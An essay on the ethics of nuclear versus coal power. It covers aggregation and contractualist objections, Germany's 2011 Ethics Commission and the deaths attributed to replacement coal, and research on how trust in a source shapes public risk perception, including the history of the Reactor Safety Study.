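Suppose a new power plant saves a million customers $50 a year each and gives each of its 1,000 neighbours an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. The customers gain $50 million a year. The neighbours' expected loss is a tenth of a death, or $1.42 million at the official American value of $14.2 million per death, so the plant easily passes a cost-benefit test. The customers could pay every neighbour $1,420 a year and keep 97% of their savings. But the plant passes even if they pay nothing and the neighbours buy none of its electricity.

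Paying the neighbours would make the arrangement fairer but might not win their agreement. Residents of a Swiss village became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when researchers added an offer of money.

The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to adding up different people's gains and losses. In his best-known example, which the website Politika retells, a man named Jones is trapped in a transmitter room during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. He is getting very painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes. If small pleasures add up without limit, some number of viewers must be large enough to justify leaving him there until the match ends. Scanlon thinks no number of viewers could justify that. In his view, rescuers should compare Jones's claim with each viewer's claim separately, and Jones's is stronger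 than any of theirs.

Energy policy involves trade-offs of this kind, since making electricity slightly cheaper for millions of people can cause a few deaths. The comparison between coal and nuclear power is harder for Scanlon's side because both cause deaths. Even if a million small savings cannot outweigh one death, it does not follow that 1,231 deaths should not outweigh one or two.

### Burdens on people not yet born

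Reactors also leave waste that remains dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted. Schreurs (2014), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, asks whether it is ethical for one generation to use the electricity and leave the waste to others. Vogt (2012), in *The Lessons of Chernobyl and Fukushima*, argues that it is not. He thinks nuclear power breaks a duty of justice between generations as long as there is no permanent store for the waste, because nobody can guarantee a stable society for 10,000 years. He follows the philosopher Robert Spaemann in holding that people today are not responsible for making their descendants prosperous but must hand on the basic conditions for prosperity undamaged.

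Cost-benefit analysis can give such burdens almost no weight. Economists usually count future costs at less than present ones, often reducing them by 3% a year. At that rate, a death 500 years from now, valued at $14.2 million when it happens, counts today as about $5. Some economists use lower rates for the distant future or refuse to discount lives at all, but anyone who wants the calculation to count people in the distant future has to make that choice on moral grounds.

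The objection applies to coal as well. Much of the carbon dioxide from a coal plant will affect the climate for centuries, and nobody can put it in a container and guard it. Vogt considers the risks of climate change no less dramatic than those of nuclear technology, and he warns that a country giving up reactors must not return to fossil fuels.

### One large disaster or many small ones

In a cost-benefit sum, a reactor with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people counts as no worse than a machine that kills exactly one person every year. Many people think the reactor is worse.

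An analyst can represent that opinion by letting harm grow faster than the number of deaths, for example as deaths to the power 1.2. One death still counts as 1, but an accident that kills 10,000 people counts as about 63,000. Multiplying that by the accident's one-in-10,000 probability gives 6.3 a year, which makes the reactor about 6.3 times as bad as the machine.

People who defend such a weighting point out that a disaster, besides killing people, can empty towns, overwhelm hospitals and leave survivors with no neighbours or relatives to help them. The 10,000 deaths that the machine causes are spread over 10,000 years, so they do not destroy any community.

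However, applying this weighting can lead to more deaths. A government that used it would accept up to six separate deaths every year to avoid the reactor. At six a year, that would be about 60,000 deaths over 10,000 years, instead of the 10,000 expected from the reactor. It would be hard to tell the families of the 50,000 additional victims that their loss mattered less because nobody else died that day.

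The wider damage is a better reason for treating the accident as worse, but an analyst can count it directly by listing the evacuated homes, the abandoned farmland and the cost of caring for survivors. People can check and dispute each item, which they can't do with an exponent. The deaths from a reactor accident also may not happen together. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months. Nearly all the other deaths in the larger estimates are from cancers that appear over decades and across a continent, much like deaths from coal smoke.

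The choice of exponent affects the comparison with coal less than one might expect. The table applies three exponents to the historical record, counting each coal death as a separate event and Chernobyl and Fukushima as one disaster each. It uses IARC's highest central estimate for Chernobyl, 16,000 deaths.

| Exponent | What each death in a 10,000-death accident counts as | Nuclear harm per terawatt-hour | Coal harm per terawatt-hour |
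|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ordinary sum) | 1 separate death | 0.19 | 24.62 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 separate deaths | 1.3 | 24.62 |
| 1.5 | 100 separate deaths | 22 | 24.62 |

At an exponent of 1.2, coal is still about 20 times worse than nuclear power. Nuclear power becomes as bad as coal only at about 1.5, where one death in a very large accident counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones. Someone could reasonably reply that the record does not include the worst possible accident, such as a meltdown upwind of a large city, but a supporter of the ordinary sum can share that doubt about the data.

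For cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, Shrader-Frechette defends the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule gives a clear answer only if people know which option's worst outcome is worse. Someone who thinks climate change could cause famine across several continents would use the rule to reject coal before nuclear power.

### Germany's Ethics Commission

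Germans had argued about these questions since the 1970s, when protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a gradual phase-out with the industry around 2000. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government gave the 17 remaining reactors an average of 12 more years. The Fukushima accident happened less than half a year later. Merkel had the seven oldest reactors and one with technical problems shut down temporarily, and appointed an Ethics Commission to consider the country's energy supply.

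The commission's 17 members met from 4 April to 28 May 2011. They included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the head of the chemical company BASF, the sociologist Ulrich Beck and Ortwin Renn, one of the researchers behind the theory of social amplification. The political scientist Schreurs, also a member, recalls that neither the nuclear industry nor environmental campaign groups had a seat, probably because Merkel wanted to avoid an ideological fight.

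The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's *Germany's energy transition* (2011) begins by conceding that Fukushima had changed how people perceived the risks of nuclear energy but not the risks themselves. Still, the members thought that people had learned something from the accident. It happened in a technically advanced country, nobody could say for weeks how far the damage would spread, and the cause was an event that the engineers had not designed the plant to withstand.

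They then described two positions that they could not reconcile. Supporters of categorical rejection hold that the possible catastrophe rules nuclear power out, whatever its probability. They gave several reasons:

- Engineers can calculate the probability of an accident only by assuming limits, such as the greatest height of a tsunami, and reality can exceed them.
- Nobody can confine the damage to one place, one period or one group of people, so there is no total to weigh against the benefits.
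- Engineers make roads and buildings safer by learning from failures, but a society cannot let reactors fail in order to learn from them.
- If the improbable accident happens, people suffer something that nobody had the authority to ask of them.

The first reason is the most useful to someone who does not already accept the conclusion, but it is as much a reason to improve the estimate as to give up on estimates. Past accidents can be counted without relying on an engineer's assumptions about tsunamis. Schreurs recalls an estimate of one accident on the scale of Chernobyl per reactor every 10,000 years. With about 430 reactors in the world, that is roughly one every 25 years, the time between Chernobyl and Fukushima. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, but a member who wanted a probability that did not depend on design limits had one available. The claim about learning is also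 too strong, since operators and regulators changed a great deal after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Supporters of comparative weighing, which the commission called a "relativising assessment", answer that no large energy source is free of risk, but that people can compare the different risks of coal, biomass, dams, wind, solar and nuclear power. In their view, the comparison should include each source's effects from mining to waste disposal and the probability of each effect, and the political process should decide how much weight each kind of harm deserves. The answer may differ between countries and change over time.

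The commission did not choose between these positions, but its members agreed that a person can rationally depart from expected value and regard one great disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same expected toll. They also agreed that a society that gives up nuclear power must take responsibility for the consequences. They found that both positions led to the conclusion that Germany should stop using its reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them, which they thought possible within ten years.

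That agreement required more from the supporters of categorical rejection than from the others. If a possible catastrophe rules a technology out whatever its probability, the lack of a replacement should not make it acceptable for another decade. By accepting the condition, they agreed to weigh the danger of a meltdown against the danger of going without the electricity.

The German churches had a similar disagreement. Vogt reports that the Catholic theologian Wilhelm Korff argued in 1979 for weighing costs against benefits, while Cardinal Höffner considered nuclear energy unjustifiable. After Chernobyl, the main Protestant church declared nuclear energy incompatible with responsibility for creation. Catholic bishops later called it a "bridge technology", which allowed them to oppose it while tolerating it for a time.

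Parliament passed the phase-out that summer by 513 votes to 79. *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* (Kersten 2012) explains that legislators adopted the commission's reasoning in the preamble to the law. Eight reactors closed for good at once, and the others were to follow by the end of 2022. Kersten, a legal scholar, calls this "delayed acceleration", because legislators described the risk as intolerable and then accepted it for eleven more years. To justify the delay, they relied on different experts, the Reactor Safety Commission, which had just found German plants highly robust. He still considers the law constitutional. Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled in 1978 that citizens must put up with some unavoidable residual risk, and parliament may reassess a known risk after a new experience of it.

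### What replaced the reactors

Both sets of grounds for the commission's conclusion depended on Germany being able to replace its reactors with something less risky. The members cited studies in which renewable energy and greater efficiency had lower health and environmental risks than nuclear power. They said this was also true of fossil fuels "to a lesser extent", if Germany kept to its climate targets. The death rates for coal do not support the claim about fossil fuels. The members also warned that Germany could not simply burn more fossil fuel or buy nuclear electricity from its neighbours.

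The temporary shutdown of the first eight reactors showed that the country could manage without 8.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. They thought this had already proved their point for those reactors, but whether the replacement was less risky depended on which power plants were running instead.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, a 2022 paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, estimates how the closures changed the output of Germany's other power plants. The economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each plant would produce, given demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the grid. They then ran it twice, once with the closures as they happened and once as if the reactors had stayed open, and used the difference to estimate the effect of the phase-out.

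Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that this held through 2019, and even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

In a working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) put the cost at $12 billion a year, more than the estimate they eventually published. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its headline from the working paper, and the figure of 1,100 still circulates. The working paper also found that even the largest estimates of the benefits, from a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, were far smaller than $12 billion a year.

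Other estimates cover a longer period. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a campaign report, estimates 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. Both work out at about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they differ mostly on how much extra fossil fuel Germany burned and hardly at all on how deadly that fuel is. A reactor that stays open might displace coal, gas, imports or wind power, depending on what else the country would have built.

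At the rate Schreurs recalls, ten reactors have a one-in-1,000 chance of a major accident each year. Closing them to avoid that chance would be worth €3 billion a year only if the accident cost €3 trillion, and €8 billion only if it cost €8 trillion. Germany's entire GDP was about €3.5 trillion in 2019. If a catastrophe counts 6.3 times as heavily, as in the earlier example, the accident would still have to cost roughly €500 billion to €1.3 trillion. Someone strongly averse to catastrophe could just about defend the closures at the lower end of that range. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the benefits of the closures were larger than the costs.

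Supporters of the phase-out can point to the growth of renewables, from about 5% of German electricity in 1998 to 23% in 2012. Some also argue that countries develop alternatives seriously only when they rule out nuclear power. But new wind and solar plants could have replaced coal while the reactors kept running. So the commission's premise was wrong about the first years of the phase-out, when a deadlier source of power mainly replaced the reactors. This undermines the argument meant to persuade people who do not reject nuclear power categorically, though it does not refute categorical rejection, which never depended on that premise.

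### The people who breathe the smoke

Defenders of the sum think this result comes from applying moral objections to only one side of a comparison. People downwind of a German coal plant never agreed to breathe its smoke, and they may not benefit from the plant, since the wind carries particles across borders to people who use none of its electricity. Its carbon dioxide will harm future generations. Coal does at least as badly as nuclear power on every count except sudden catastrophe.

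People killed by the smoke are also easy to overlook because, as Deschenes notes, it is hard to trace a death from air pollution to a particular plant. A death rate includes them, so a voter who refuses to consider it because lives are not numbers may ignore the larger group of victims.

A critic could consistently reject both coal and nuclear power in the long run, as many German Greens do. But when a reactor closes, other plants must produce more that year or people must use less electricity. If coal fills the gap, the government has imposed a risk on people who did not consent to it.

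Defenders of cost-benefit analysis make a mistake of their own when they overlook other ways to compare options. Shrader-Frechette (2003), in a review of Sunstein's *Risk and Reason*, quotes him as offering a choice between "uninformed stabs in the dark" and "cost-benefit balancing". But a government can publish the deaths on each side and also ask who agreed to the risk, who gains, and whether the losers could receive compensation, without treating the total as the answer.

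### What each person could reasonably reject

Scanlon's contractualism is the best-developed attempt to compare people's claims without adding them up. It holds that an action is right if we can justify it to each person by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so the best policy is the one that gives the person with the strongest objection the least to object to.

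Risk makes this view difficult to apply. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that outside thought experiments no action is certain to harm anyone. She argues that a ban on adding up harms to different people either ends up adding them after all or forbids all risky conduct. If we judge policies by how they turn out, as Scanlon originally did, the person who dies always has the strongest objection. Every energy source eventually kills someone, even if only a worker who falls from a wind turbine, so this rule gives no way to distinguish a wind farm from a coal plant.

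The philosopher Johann Frick tried to solve the problem in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) by judging each person's objection before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless the government chooses one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
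- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children in full health but does not work for 1,000 children whose names the government knows, and they will die.

Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths, so they count about the same in the sum, but Frick distinguishes them. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1, so a parent thinking only of her own child would choose Vaccine 2. The government can tell every family, including those whose children die, that it did what was best for their child. It could not say that to the families of the 1,000 named children who would die under Vaccine 3, because Vaccine 1 would have been far better for those children.

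Rüger calls this argument seductive but rejects it. In one of his examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes a bystander choose which boxes he will shoot at. If he shoots at the one box with weak glass, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, their stronger glass cracks and permanently disfigures the people inside, lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see who is in the weak box, contractualists say that she must save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak box. The expected wellbeing of each is then 9.62 if one dies and 9.52 if the other 25 are disfigured, so Frick's test favours letting one die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make the death acceptable.

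The people who will die from next year's coal smoke are in a similar position to the hostage in the opaque box. Nobody knows who they are, but some people will die. If Rüger is right, their anonymity does not weaken their claims.

Contractualists have not settled the matter. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they face. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, objected that the ban on adding up different people's claims could require rescuers to give a smaller group an equal chance and so save fewer lives. After reading Frick's argument, Scanlon came to accept that risks should be judged in advance. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says that his two particular contributions to the debate, including the theory itself, "may well have been mistakes".

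Still, one can apply Frick's test to the choice between coal and nuclear power. If the 1,231 yearly deaths from fifty terawatt-hours of coal power fell evenly on 50 million people, each person would have about a one-in-41,000 chance of dying from it each year. In practice, people who live close to the plants have a higher chance. If a reactor had a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that killed 10,000 people, all of them among the nearest 100,000 residents, each of those residents would have a one-in-100,000 chance of dying from it each year. Even on this assumption, which is unfavorable to nuclear power, the strongest objection to coal is more than twice as strong as the strongest objection to the reactor, and the comparison doesn't add up deaths across people.

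The death rates leave out the risk that the reactor's neighbours will lose their homes. If an accident would drive out all 100,000 of them, each has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing their home. Someone who thought losing a home was at least a seventh as bad as dying could reasonably prefer the coal. Most people probably would not think it that bad, but sane and well-informed neighbours could disagree.

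The neighbours' objection is much stronger when the alternative is wind or solar power, which exposes hardly anyone to a comparable danger. A government following Frick's test would therefore usually replace its coal plants with renewables before replacing its reactors, whereas Germany replaced its reactors first.

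## The view that people judge the numbers by who offers them

Many researchers think cost-benefit arguments lose because people who cannot check a figure judge it by what they think of whoever supplied it. Someone who lives near a reactor, for example, did not work out the probability of a meltdown, cannot check it, and probably heard it from a company or ministry that wanted the reactor built. Arguments about consent and fairness, by contrast, usually take the accident figures as given.

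### A number that the listener cannot check

*The Effect of Social Trust on Citizens' Health Risk Perception*, a study of people living near a petrochemical complex, gives the usual reasoning that most people do not know enough science to judge the risks and benefits of an industrial plant, so they depend on the companies and officials who manage it. *The Psychological Process of Residents' Acceptance of Local Shale Gas Exploitation* applies the same idea to gas drilling in China. Residents who trust the firms and regulators in charge should see fewer risks and more benefits, and so be more willing to accept the drilling.

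Doubts about a source can greatly change an estimate of risk. Suppose a company says that its reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of a major accident each year. A neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is badly mistaken or hiding something, in which case she would put the risk at one in 1,000. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about one in 10,000. If the accident would kill 10,000 people, the company expects 0.01 deaths a year, while she expects one without making any error of reasoning.

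Nearly all of her estimate comes from her doubt about the company. If engineers made the reactor ten times safer and the company announced a risk of one in 10 million, her estimate would fall by less than 1%. If her doubt fell from 10% to 1%, her estimate would drop to about a ninth of what it was. A company that keeps improving its safety figures may therefore get almost no credit for doing so.

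Her fear could be reasonable given what she knows, even if the company's figure is right. Campaigners against nuclear power also have a cause to promote, so a careful listener would discount their figures too.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic, whose surveys had measured how much people dreaded different hazards, came to think that distrust was central to disputes about them. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), he argued that these disputes were a side effect of American participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He thought social and technological changes that systematically destroyed trust had amplified them.

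His best-known evidence concerns trust asymmetry, the claim that bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. In a 1992 survey, which he later published as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), people imagined a nuclear plant in their own community and rated how much each of 45 possible news events, considered on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. The bad events had much larger effects. The good event with the largest effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

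Slovic suggested several reasons. An accident or a lie is a specific event that makes news, while safe operation gives reporters no event to cover. People also find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news, and those who distrust a plant tend to avoid contact with it that might change their minds.

The survey asked about 45 imaginary events, and it is hard to match good news with bad news of the same size in such a list. For example, everyone expects a plant to train its staff well, so news that it does is less remarkable than news that it lied to inspectors.

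A stronger challenge came from research on people's existing opinions. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues surveyed people about the nuclear and food industries. People's trust in an industry after hearing news about it depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they had trusted the industry before. Those who already distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. People who distrusted the nuclear industry also saw good news as less positive, and found bad news more informative than good news.

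Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon examined the same question in a 2004 British study of genetically modified food, *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*. They too found that negative events had more effect than positive ones on average, but that people's responses also depended on their existing opinions.

The two accounts predict different things after an accident. If bad news outweighs good news, almost everyone should lose trust in the industry, and that trust should take years to recover. If earlier trust persists, opponents should treat the accident as confirmation of their distrust, while many supporters explain it away. A fall in average confidence, such as Germany's after Fukushima, could hide this difference.

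The comparison with coal is good news for the nuclear industry, but the people who most need persuading give good news about the industry the least weight. Cvetkovich and his co-authors doubt that people keep a running tally of an industry's good and bad deeds. They suggest that people trust managers who seem to share the values that matter in the situation.

### Three experiments with outrage

Peter Sandman, an American adviser on risk communication, distinguishes a risk's "hazard", the expected harm, from "outrage", the public's anger about how it is managed. Outrage depends on matters such as secrecy, discourtesy and whether residents have any say. If Sandman is right, a company that responds to outrage with better data on hazard does not address the reasons people are angry.

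Surveys that ask people to rate a list of hazards cannot test this view, because secrecy and rudeness describe the people managing a hazard rather than the hazard itself. For *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) therefore wrote fictional newspaper stories and showed different versions to New Jersey residents. A state environmental official behaved differently across the versions but gave the same assurances about the danger.

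The first experiment found only weak evidence that an official's manner changes how people judge risk. Its 86 participants read one story about leaking barrels of chemicals and another about a planned waste incinerator. In some versions the official shared information willingly and admitted that there was a small risk. In others he held back facts and implied that residents were silly to worry. Among readers of the barrel story, 85% said the secretive official would make them angry, compared with 43% for the open one. But those who read about the secretive official rated the risk only slightly higher, 4.59 against 4.18 on a six-point scale, and a gap that small could have been chance. The gap in risk ratings was even smaller for the incinerator story.

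The researchers suspected that participants, who had taken the stories home, had gone back and picked out the sentences about risk. In the second experiment, 156 people had to answer immediately without rereading, and the contrast between the versions was much stronger. In one, the official answered questions at a public meeting and handed out a list of the chemicals. In the other, he refused to name them because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the story described the residents as outraged. In both, he said that most of the chemicals resembled laundry detergents. Readers rated the seriousness of the risk at 2.65 after the first version and 4.96 after the second.

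The two groups' technical information was not quite identical, although Sandman and his co-authors say it was. The second story added that the exact composition of the chemicals was still unknown. A reader who learns that an official will not say what is in a leaking barrel has good reason to think it more dangerous. The neighbours' anger is weaker evidence, but they may know something the newspaper does not. The experiment shows that people draw conclusions from secrecy, but it is less informative about whether contempt alone makes a hazard seem worse.

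The third experiment, the largest and most carefully designed, had 595 participants read about a spill of perchloroethylene, a toxic solvent. The helpful official promised to test nearby wells and consider tougher rules, while the unhelpful one told residents to arrange their own tests. The researchers also varied the amount of technical detail. In one further version, they made the spill about 100,000 times worse by raising the solvent's toxicity, people's exposure and the number of people exposed.

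The table gives the average risk ratings from all three experiments. The figures for the third experiment are averages of the answers to three questions, about seriousness, importance and worry, and cover the 499 people who read about the smaller spill.

| Experiment | Participants | Story | Rating with a helpful official | Rating with an unhelpful official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86 | Leaking barrels | 4.18 | 4.59 |
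| First | 86 | Planned incinerator | 3.19 | 3.44 |
| Second | 156 | Leaking barrels | 2.65 | 4.96 |
| Third | 499 | Solvent spill | 4.47 | 4.73 |

The effect in the third experiment is too consistent to be chance, but it is small, about a quarter of the typical spread between readers. It did not change what people said they would do, as readers of the two versions were about equally willing to spend $500 on testing their water.

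The spill that was 100,000 times worse seemed only slightly more serious to readers, and it did not worry them more. Extra paragraphs of technical detail made no difference, and readers did not notice that they had received more. People who read about the unhelpful official thought the story contained less detail, though it contained just as much.

The official's conduct had only a small effect, explaining just under 1% of the variation in perceived risk. People's general intolerance of pollution, such as agreeing that the public can demand zero pollution from industry, explained about 7%. The official's conduct affected readers more than the size of the danger did, but mainly because the size of the danger hardly affected them.

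People's indifference to a 100,000-fold difference also supports the view that the public misjudges risk, because probability neglect would produce the same result. Each person read only one story and had nothing to compare the figures with, which could explain the indifference. But readers in the pilot studies did recognise that exposure and toxicity were higher in the worse spill, and this barely changed how serious they thought it was.

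When Sandman posted *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* on his website in 2000, he wrote that his conviction about outrage was based on two decades of consulting and "a scant handful of empirical research studies". The experiments support a modest version of his claim.

### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

American officials gave the public reason to doubt their figures. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Its 1957 report on a worst-case reactor accident described alarming consequences, but nobody could say how likely such an accident was. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an official history named after the report number of a later study, describes the attempts to fix this. A 1965 update found worse consequences because reactors had grown larger. A firm hired by the commission put the probability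 between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year, a range too wide and too optimistic to be believed. The commission did not publish the update.

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see it. The commission refused but promised a new study, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed. About 60 people worked on it for three years. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission before they finished, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final version.

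Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of something that had never happened in an American commercial reactor. They used two kinds of diagram:

- An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works.
- A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces back the combinations of faulty pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it.

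If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the chance of both is one in 100,000 a year. Adding up the chances of every sequence of failures that ended in a melted core gave one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. A single earthquake could break the pipe and disable the cooling, and a badly trained crew could make the same mistake on two pumps. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and their probability is hard to estimate.

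The Executive Summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) presented the results as risk comparisons, which explain an unfamiliar risk by comparing it with a familiar one. It estimated that someone living near a reactor had a one-in-5-billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, and that a hundred reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteor was to kill that many in an American city. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had already told Congress that a major accident was as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

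These comparisons counted only prompt deaths. The study also estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor each year would cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in all. That estimate appeared several pages after the charts. The study explained in a note that it had no comparable long-term data for fires, explosions and other accidents.

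In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the regulator, complained that the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for a new one. The NRC instead appointed a panel to review the whole study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the margins of error were too narrow. They also criticised the treatment of earthquakes, fires and common-cause failures.

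The panel was harsher about the Executive Summary, which it thought was written for the public in a "generally soothing tone". Outside reviewers had repeatedly asked the study's staff to label the deaths in the charts as "early fatalities", but the staff had not done so. One reviewer told the panel that 34 of the 45 deficiencies his company had found in the draft remained in the final version. The panel added that public perception of nuclear risk depended heavily on the NRC's credibility.

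In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the Executive Summary. They also said they no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, though they still supported the method where there were enough data. *The New York Times* ran the story under the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study".

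About ten weeks later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The study's figures implied a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year with 100 reactors running. The country had fewer than that, so the chance of a melt in the three and a half years between the study's publication and the accident was below one in 50.

The accident could have been bad luck, but it gave a resident good reason to become more suspicious. Suppose she had thought there was a 10% chance that core melts were ten times as likely as the study's estimate. By Bayes' rule, the accident should have raised that chance to about 50%, while the same years without an accident should have lowered it only to about 9%. Trust asymmetry does not have to be a bias, because when accidents are supposed to be very rare, one accident is much stronger evidence than several years without one.

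The accident also improved the study's standing among engineers. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that engineers took up the study's method again once they no longer had to use it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. He argues in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) that this success has obscured decades of frustrated attempts to calculate accident probabilities.

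The numbers may not have been far wrong. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that they were probably pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Robert Budnitz, a member of the review panel, said four decades later that the frequencies were "more or less right".

A resident who distrusted the summary in 1975 was therefore right to doubt its authors' confidence and to suspect that they had left things out of the charts. She would have had less reason to conclude that the real danger was hundreds of times greater. The accident followed so soon after the regulator withdrew its support for the summary that nobody can tell how many people turned against nuclear power because of the withdrawal.

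### Distrust of people who reason by sums

People may distrust someone for making a cost-benefit argument at all. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) studied this with moral dilemmas in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. In one typical dilemma, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would push him, because one death is better than five, but most people think better of someone who refuses.

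People also entrust more money to someone who has rejected the sacrifice. They did so in a trust game, in which one player hands money to a partner, the amount grows, and the partner decides how much to return.

Everett and his co-authors think this preference may explain why people hold such moral rules, since someone who will not harm an individual, whatever the total benefit, makes a safer friend or ally. In a Cornell University press release on Newswise, Pizarro said that people want partners who will stay loyal to them and respect them even if the costs and benefits favour doing otherwise. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman makes the similar point that a person who judges only by consequences might some day decide to break a rule that protects you.

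This could apply to a reactor. A company that justifies the risk to its neighbours by the benefit to everyone else is also telling them that it would put the total benefit ahead of their safety if the two conflicted.

FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists one replication of the basic finding, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and records it as successful. Bostyn and Roets also checked whether people who reject the sacrifice deserve the extra trust. They cooperated more in a game where players contribute to a common pot, but returned no more money in trust games.

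Later research narrowed the claim. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) separated two parts of utilitarianism in four studies with 2,086 people: the willingness to harm some people to help more, and the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, including that of strangers. People consistently distrusted the first. They disliked the second less strongly, and they disliked it in friends and spouses but not in political leaders. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) challenges the general rule more directly, as its title suggests.

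The case for replacing coal with nuclear power is closer to the second part. Nobody proposes to kill a reactor's neighbours to save people from smoke, and an accident would not help anyone. A minister who says that strangers' health matters as much as her own constituents' safety is being impartial, which voters seem to tolerate in a leader. The neighbours may see it differently, since she is asking them to take the risk. None of these studies tested arguments about energy, so the connection is only a plausible guess.

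### Which scientists people accept as experts

The theory of cultural cognition traces people's beliefs about risk to the values of their group. This explains why people who distrust companies and ministries may still distrust the figures when independent scientists present them.

Researchers usually place people's values on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to concern for the community. People who value hierarchy and individual enterprise tend to play down the dangers of industry, because taking those dangers seriously would justify restrictions on business. People who value equality and community are more suspicious of industry, and so more ready to believe it is dangerous. Both sides also have social reasons to keep their views, since a person who changes sides on a contested question may lose the respect of friends.

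*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) tested whether values also affect whom people regard as an expert. The study described a scientist with elite credentials and varied his position on climate change, nuclear waste disposal or laws allowing citizens to carry concealed guns. Participants then said whether they considered him an expert.

Their answers depended heavily on whether he agreed with their side. When he said that the evidence on climate change was unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 percentage points less likely than individualists to call him an expert. When he called climate change an established risk, individualists doubted him more. The results for nuclear waste were similar.

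This can also distort people's impression of what most scientists believe. According to The Journalist's Resource, 78% of egalitarians with communitarian values thought that most expert scientists agreed that the world was warming, while 81% of individualists with hierarchical values thought that scientists were divided or mostly disagreed. The researchers chose their topics partly because expert bodies had already reported on them. The US National Academy of Sciences, according to Yale Scientific, had concluded that human activity was warming the climate and that deep underground storage of nuclear waste was safe. Liberals who accept the first conclusion and conservatives who accept the second could each accuse the other side of ignoring the science.

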